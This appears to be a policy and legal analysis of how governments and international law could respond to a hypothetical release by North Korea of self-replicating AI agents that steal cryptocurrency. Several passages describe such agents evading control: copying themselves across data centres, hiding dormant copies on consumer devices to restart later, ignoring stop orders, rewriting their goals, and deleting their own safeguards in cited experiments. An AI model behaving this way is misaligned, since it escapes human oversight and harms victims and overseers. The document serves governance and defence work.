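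Both of the first two classes have drawbacks. Isolating one data centre at a time would give the agents time to copy themselves elsewhere, but few governments would shut down whole cloud regions over stolen cryptocurrency. As a middle course, many hosting companies could remove agents at the same time without closing their data centres, which would require the kind of coordination that Kraprayoon and colleagues propose.

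Gruetzemacher also insists on neutralising the threat before lifting containment, since otherwise the incident would start again. An AI might hide pieces of its model on many consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts it once the authorities relax. That example assumes an AI far more capable than agents would need to be to steal, but simple dormant copies could cause the same problem.

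The framework covers what to do in much more detail than who should do it. It leaves out detection and geopolitics, although Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a response would require either coordinating internationally or violating other countries' sovereignty.

### Who would take charge

The United States has come closest to answering that question, with a bill that had not become law by late November 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the secretary of homeland security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. A company that defied an order could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

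The bill would do little about North Korean agents running on an open-weight model. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that offer them to others as a service and earn at least $500 million a year from them. The small models that did best in the replication experiments probably cost much less to train. The secretary could update the definitions, based partly on how companies release their models, but developers still couldn't shut down downloaded copies.

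The bill would be more useful if the agents depended on a large company's model, as some of Kimsuky's work does. But the company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and the agents in the earlier growth illustration could double in that time.

The main sponsor of the AI kill switch bill, Democratic congressman Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to pass it before new members took their seats in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A campaigner quoted in Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026) instead hoped the next Congress would act.

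Existing American arrangements are mostly voluntary. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, describes plans for a federal capacity to respond to AI incidents, based on collaboration with industry. An executive order in June 2026 set up a clearing house for AI-related cybersecurity. According to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), CISA narrowed it in August to sorting reports of software flaws and removing duplicates. That could help vendors fix the flaws that agents exploit, but it would not put anyone in charge of removing the agents.

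Other countries have agencies that could respond immediately, such as Britain's NCSC, which helped coordinate the response to WannaCry. Australia set up a taskforce after the Medicare breach, but there a known company could switch off its own agent. None of these bodies is publicly known to have a mandate to lead the response to self-replicating agents that have no operator.

A security company that found such agents would probably report them to its national response team. That team could warn its counterparts abroad within hours, but it could not order a foreign hosting company to switch off a machine.

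## Who would be responsible in law

If a national response team has no power over a foreign hosting company, international law might oblige that company's government to act. North Korea would also be legally responsible for releasing the agents, even if it could no longer stop them. Both rules would be hard to enforce. North Korea has not accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), and some influential governments doubt that host countries have any binding duty in cyberspace.

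### Releasing the agents

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main rules on state responsibility in 59 articles, which appear in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but states and courts widely accept them as a statement of customary law, according to *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal study of whether states could build agents that obey their treaties.

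A state is responsible for an act if the act counts as its own and breaches an obligation to another state. Investigators first have to find out who released the agents (technical attribution). Lawyers then decide whether the release counts as North Korea's act (legal attribution).

The release would be easy to attribute to North Korea in law. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs is the conduct of the state, and the Reconnaissance General Bureau is plainly an organ. Article 7, as quoted by the International Committee of the Red Cross, applies the same rule to an organ that "exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions". North Korea would therefore be responsible even if a small team released the agents without telling the leadership, provided the team was acting in its official capacity.

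The obligation that the release would breach is less clear. No treaty specifically forbids a state from stealing cryptocurrency from a foreign company. The best candidate is the duty to respect other states' sovereignty. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by legal experts convened by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, treats a remote operation as a violation if it causes physical damage or puts equipment out of action. The experts could not agree about milder effects. By that test, an agent that disabled a hospital's computers would breach international law, but one that only used a graphics processor without permission might not.

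Britain goes further and denies that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. It asks whether an operation coerces another state over its own affairs, which stealing for money hardly does. Thousands of small thefts could therefore make a weaker legal case than an attack that disables one hospital, even if the thefts cost more.

### Are the agents' later acts North Korea's too?

Suppose a copy robs an exchange in Brazil six months after the release, when the unit can no longer reach it. The law is less settled here because the Commission wrote its articles with people in mind. Its commentary says an act of state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group". Under the broad reading of "some" in *Treaty-Following AI*, it would be enough for people to have deployed and instructed the agent. Other scholars think current law does not extend that far.

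If the generous reading is right, lawyers could connect the agents to the state in four ways.

| Legal route | What it requires | What happens when the operator loses control |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 4 and 7 | The agents count as part of a state organ | Little changes, because an organ's acts count even when it disobeys |
| "Complete dependence", from the ICJ's Nicaragua judgment of 1986 | The agents rely on the state and serve as its instrument | The argument weakens, because the agents rent or steal their own machines |
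| Article 8 | The agents act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | The original instructions remain, but the control is gone |
| Article 11 | The state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own | The argument survives, but North Korea would probably deny everything |

The study favours the last three routes, which do not require a state to give its agents special legal status. It argues that a state controls its agents because it supplies their computing power and can pause them at any moment. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* likewise treats the ability to order an operation to stop as evidence of control. This reasoning suits the loyal agents the study describes, but not agents that pay for their own servers and ignore stop orders. An operator that lost control of its agents would also lose part of its legal connection to them, which would reward carelessness.

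Article 8 still gives some basis for holding North Korea responsible for the Brazilian theft, because the theft carried out its instruction to earn money. The basis is weaker for an attack on a hospital to obtain computing power, which is further from the instructions. Article 11 might apply if Pyongyang kept accepting the agents' payments, since *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that a state could tacitly endorse its agents' conduct by continuing to support them. But accepting the money in silence falls some way short of acknowledging a theft.

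Victims have a simpler argument that does not require deciding what an agent is. They could compare the agents to drifting sea mines and argue that releasing them was North Korea's act and that the later thefts are damage caused by that act. Whether an agent exceeded its instructions would then matter only in deciding whether the release caused the theft.

This seems to be the strongest case against North Korea, but it weakens as the chain of events gets longer. Theft is an obvious result of releasing agents told to earn cryptocurrency. Damage is harder to trace to Pyongyang if a rival gang has taken over the agents or a copy has rewritten its own goals. The evidence may also be poor. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, warn that attribution is becoming more vulnerable to machine-generated false signals, especially when no human directly supervises the agents.

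The company that published the open-weight model would have no direct responsibility under these rules, which bind states. Victims could sue it only under national law.

### A duty to stop what it cannot stop

Article 30 requires a state to end a wrongful act that is still going on and, where circumstances call for it, to promise not to repeat it. Article 31 requires full reparation for the injury. North Korea could argue that Article 30 doesn't apply because it released the agents on a single day and only the effects continue, and the articles do distinguish a completed act with lasting effects from a continuing one. But North Korea probably also has a duty to prevent its agents from harming other states, and breaches that duty every day that it fails to do what it can.

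An operator that has lost its command link could still stop releasing replacements, refuse the agents' payments and stop funding their servers. It could also give defenders the agents' code, the addresses of known copies and wallets, and any key that signs stop orders. These steps would not guarantee that every copy stopped, but a duty to stop is more useful if it covers them than if it lapses as soon as complete success becomes impossible.

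If it were materially impossible for North Korea to restore the earlier situation, the articles would excuse it from doing so, but it would have to pay compensation for the loss. A tribunal could reduce the sum if the victims had contributed to the loss through negligence, for example by leaving a widely publicised security hole open for months. North Korea could have used that argument against many of the hospitals hit by WannaCry.

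North Korea might instead plead force majeure, the defence that events made it impossible to comply. Article 23 of *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts 2001* (Trans-Lex, 2001) requires an irresistible force or an unforeseen event that is beyond the state's control and makes compliance materially impossible. The defence fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation, alone or together with other factors, or if the state had assumed the risk. *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict* (Albader, 2023) examines each of these conditions for autonomous weapons.

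The release would fail the test because nothing forced the unit to release the agents. The defence could only cover the later failure to stop them, and the two exceptions are the main obstacle to that. The unit caused the problem itself if it left out a recall mechanism to save time, and it knowingly accepted the risk if it did so for fear that an enemy would use the mechanism. It would also struggle to call the loss of control unforeseen, since researchers had published experiments in which agents deleted their own safeguards.

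North Korea would have a better argument if it had built and tested a good recall system and an outsider had sabotaged it. In its commentary, the Commission accepts that a state may contribute to a situation in good faith without the situation being "due" to its conduct. But a hurried unit is likely to skip the precautions that would help North Korea qualify for this exception.

### The states whose machines host copies

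In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because the mines could not have been laid without its knowledge and it had not warned approaching ships. The court did not find that Albania had laid the mines itself. The judgment is the main authority for due diligence, a state's duty not to knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights.

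The court also said that a state does not automatically know about everything that happens on its territory. A government would therefore not be in breach simply because a copy was running in one of its data centres, but it could be if it did nothing after a victim sent it the machine's address.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies this duty to cyberspace. A state must take all feasible measures to end an operation from its territory that affects another state's rights and has serious adverse consequences. Its experts did not think that a state has to monitor its networks in advance, and a poor country need not do what it lacks the means to do. One copy that steals $20 a day may not meet the requirement of serious consequences, so a victim would have to persuade the host state to consider the copies' combined damage.

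The UN has a similar but voluntary rule. In 2015 a group of governmental experts agreed on eleven norms for state conduct in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on all states to follow them. Under these norms, states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts by digital means, and they should respond to reasonable requests to stop attacks on another country's critical infrastructure.

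Governments disagree about whether these norms reflect a binding duty. France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands are among those that think they do. Britain argued in 2021 that states had called the norm non-binding and that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific rule for cyberspace. Israel has expressed similar doubts, and the United States has not accepted the duty as binding. Some lawyers add that the Commission's separate articles on cross-border harm concern harm with "physical consequences", which stolen coins do not have. The legal scholar Talita Dias, quoted in *Treaty-Following AI*, finds that most states that have commented think due diligence applies online as well as offline.

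The dispute matters in practice because agents that need powerful processors would look for them where there are many. A binding duty would therefore fall heavily on the United States, which has more large data centres than any other country. Washington would probably order American companies to remove the agents anyway, but treating the duty as optional would weaken its position in demanding the same of Beijing.

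North Korea could also have a duty of due diligence. If it denied that the agents were its own but let somebody run them from its territory, a victim could argue that it had at least failed to stop them. The victim would then not have to prove that a state organ had released them.

### Removing copies from somebody else's country

The Corfu Channel judgment also deals with clean-up. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's permission and cut 22 mines. Britain said it needed the mines as evidence. The court unanimously held that the sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty, even though Albania was at fault for the danger. A state that deletes agents from foreign computers would have to explain why its case is different.

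Consent is the safest legal basis, and the French-led PlugX clean-up relied on it. A government can consent to action on its territory, but its own law may still require a court order before anyone alters a private computer. Getting consent also takes time, during which the agents could move.

Countermeasures are acts that would normally be unlawful but that an injured state may take to make a wrongdoer comply. A victim could take them against North Korea. But if the copies were running in Brazil, and Brazil had done nothing wrong, North Korea's offence would not justify interfering with Brazilian computers. The victim would need to show that Brazil had breached its own duty of due diligence, for example by ignoring repeated warnings. A government that denies that this duty is binding therefore gives up a possible legal basis for removing copies from computers abroad.

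A victim state that takes countermeasures must normally ask the host state to comply first, keep its response proportionate and avoid the use of force. It may skip the usual notice when it must act urgently to protect its rights.

Article 25, on necessity, can justify action against a host that has done nothing wrong. The action must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the host. Action in response to small thefts would almost certainly fail this test, since the victims could block traffic, patch their machines or freeze funds instead. Action would be much more likely to pass if the agents were about to disable a power grid and were running in a country whose government could not respond.

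A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the situation. This could rule out the plea for a government whose own intelligence agency had lost the attack code that the agents used, as the NSA lost the exploit used in WannaCry. Even if the plea succeeds, the state may have to pay for damage it causes, for example if its deletion command crashes a hospital's server.

| Basis | Would it cover deletion in a country that refuses to help? | Main difficulty |
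|---|---|---|
| Consent | No | The host can say no or take too long |
| Countermeasures | Perhaps, if the host has breached a binding duty | Governments dispute that the duty exists |
| Necessity | Perhaps, in an emergency | Ordinary theft is not grave enough |

States have been more relaxed in practice than these rules suggest. In 2019 French gendarmes took over a server that controlled a worm called Retadup and used it to remove the worm from about 850,000 computers, many of them in Latin America. No government is known to have protested. The operation was similar to the option Sekoia had but didn't use, which was to clean every machine that contacted its server. Governments may have tolerated the French operation because it was helpful and did no visible damage. They might react differently if American military hackers entered a Chinese data centre to hunt for North Korean AI agents.

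Private companies may soon do some of this work. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes an American presidential memorandum from the summer of 2026 that lets approved companies, under federal control, act against foreign cybercrime groups. The memorandum excludes groups that are part of a foreign government or operate wholly under its direction. If American intelligence cannot show a link to a government, however, companies may target the group. A North Korean hacking unit would be off limits, but its escaped agents might not be, because nobody would be directing them. The memorandum does not appear to settle whether agents without an operator count as a "group". Under international law, the United States would probably be responsible for the companies' actions, since they would be acting on its instructions.

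### Cosmos 954, and a bill half paid

The closest precedent for a state paying to clean up something it could no longer control is Cosmos 954, a Soviet naval reconnaissance satellite with a nuclear reactor on board. Its operators meant to move the reactor to a higher orbit at the end of the mission, but the system for doing so failed. On 24 January 1978 the satellite broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canadian and American teams searched for the debris until October.

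Canada then sent the Soviet Union a claim for only the extra costs of the operation, leaving out expenses such as the regular salaries of the staff involved.

| | Canadian dollars | Share of the total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's total cost | 13.97 million | 100 percent |
| Canada's claim, January 1979 | 6.04 million | 43 percent |
| Soviet payment agreed, April 1981 | 3 million | 21 percent |

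The Soviet Union paid about half the claim, more than three years after the crash, and did not admit liability. A government that spent $100 million removing agents would get back about $21 million if it recovered the same share of its costs as Canada did.

Canada had legal advantages that a victim of North Korean agents would lack. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object is liable for any damage it does on the ground, even if no one was at fault. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty, and nobody seriously doubted whose satellite it was. No such treaty exists for AI agents. *Treaty-Following AI* discusses a similar regime, but says that negotiating one would probably take too long to help in the near future.

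The two sides could also have argued for years about what counted as damage. The debris hurt nobody and fell mostly on empty land, and the treaty defines damage as death, injury, or property loss or damage. Canada argued that radioactive debris made its land unfit for use. A government that cleaned thousands of computers would face a similar objection, because a machine that hosts an idle copy still works. It might best reply that the owner cannot trust the machine until it has been cleaned.

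### A duty to warn

Canada also complained that the Soviet Union had not warned it that the satellite was coming down. Eight years later Soviet officials were again slow to tell other countries about a nuclear danger, after the explosion at Chernobyl. Monitors at a Swedish power station picked up the radiation on 28 April 1986, two days after the accident and before Moscow had announced it. By the end of September governments had agreed on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

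The convention requires a state to immediately notify countries that an accident may affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and to give the accident's time, place and nature. The state must then supply whatever information would help others limit the harm, name a contact point and respond promptly to questions. The convention applies to reactors wherever they are, so it would cover another accident like the crash of the Cosmos 954 satellite.

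A similar treaty for AI agents could require the operator to report when it released them, which model they use, how they spread, and which wallets and addresses they contact. It should require the operator to report losing contact with the agents immediately, rather than after investigating, to avoid a delay like OpenAI's after the Medicare breach. The UN has had a directory of national contacts for serious cyber incidents since 2024, so governments at least have a channel for warning each other.

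Secrecy is the weak point of the nuclear model. The nuclear convention does not oblige states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, though they may choose to. An equivalent exception for secret cyber operations would cover almost every agent that a state hacking unit releases, but without one, few states with such units would sign a similar convention. North Korea signed the nuclear convention in 1986 but never ratified it.

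Current proposals for reporting are mostly domestic. The Just Security article recommends that American officials tell congressional committees when AI operations exceed their limits, which would not warn foreign victims. Britain plans to make providers of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours and to extend its rules to data centres, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). That could uncover copies of the agents on British machines sooner, but it puts the duty on the victims, who know much less about the agents than the state that released them.

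### What enforcement against North Korea has amounted to

No government is known to have brought an international claim against North Korea over WannaCry. Governments responded with public blame, an American indictment and sanctions, none of which compensated the hospitals affected. In 2020 the European Union used its cyber sanctions for the first time, against targets that included Chosun Expo, the alleged front company that employed the indicted programmer.

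There is no obvious court or international body that could enforce a claim against North Korea. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction. The Security Council could order North Korea to cooperate, but Russia could veto the order, as it did when it ended the monitoring of sanctions. Victims can sue in American courts because the United States lists North Korea as a state sponsor of terrorism, which removes part of its usual immunity. In 2018 a court in Washington ordered North Korea to pay $501 million over the death of Otto Warmbier, an American student it had imprisoned. North Korea ignored the case, so his parents had to look for its assets. In 2022 a court awarded them about $240,000 that New York State had seized from a North Korean bank.

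Even a state that wins compensation at the ICJ can wait decades to be paid. The court ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000 in 1949, but the two countries did not reach a settlement until the 1990s.

The most effective remedy so far has been to catch stolen money before North Korea can spend it, as companies and investigators did with nearly half of the Binance haul. This requires no ruling on state responsibility, but it would work poorly against agents that spend their earnings as they go. A creditor would do better to pursue North Korea's other assets, but foreign courts can reach few of them.

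### Would the Manchester Compact assign the duty?

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement on AI called the Manchester Compact, which Britain wants to conclude during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails:

- People can make AI do what they want, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
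- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the four specifies a state that must contain escaped agents, pay for a clean-up or let others remove copies from its territory. The first comes closest, but it covers whether people can intervene rather than who must. The second would speed up warnings from developers, but in this scenario the warning would have to come from a secret military unit.

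Britain could still add such duties, because the compact is only a proposal. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. Their support would also matter for containment, because they have much of the world's computing power. North Korea is not in the G20 and would have little reason to sign.

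Legal scholars have suggested more specific terms. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests a treaty could make states responsible for every AI system deployed under their jurisdiction or control, which would settle whether an agent's acts are the state's own. It also proposes building agents that refuse to break a chosen treaty, though it concedes that current agents are too unreliable for this. A North Korean unit could also leave that feature out. Writers at Just Security would rather start from existing international law than from rules written for AI.

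Host states could agree in advance, without North Korea, how quickly each must act on a report of a self-replicating agent, and consent to the use of a tested deletion command in any state that misses the deadline. The ten countries that cleaned PlugX from their networks gave similar permission case by case, after the worm had been spreading for about four years.
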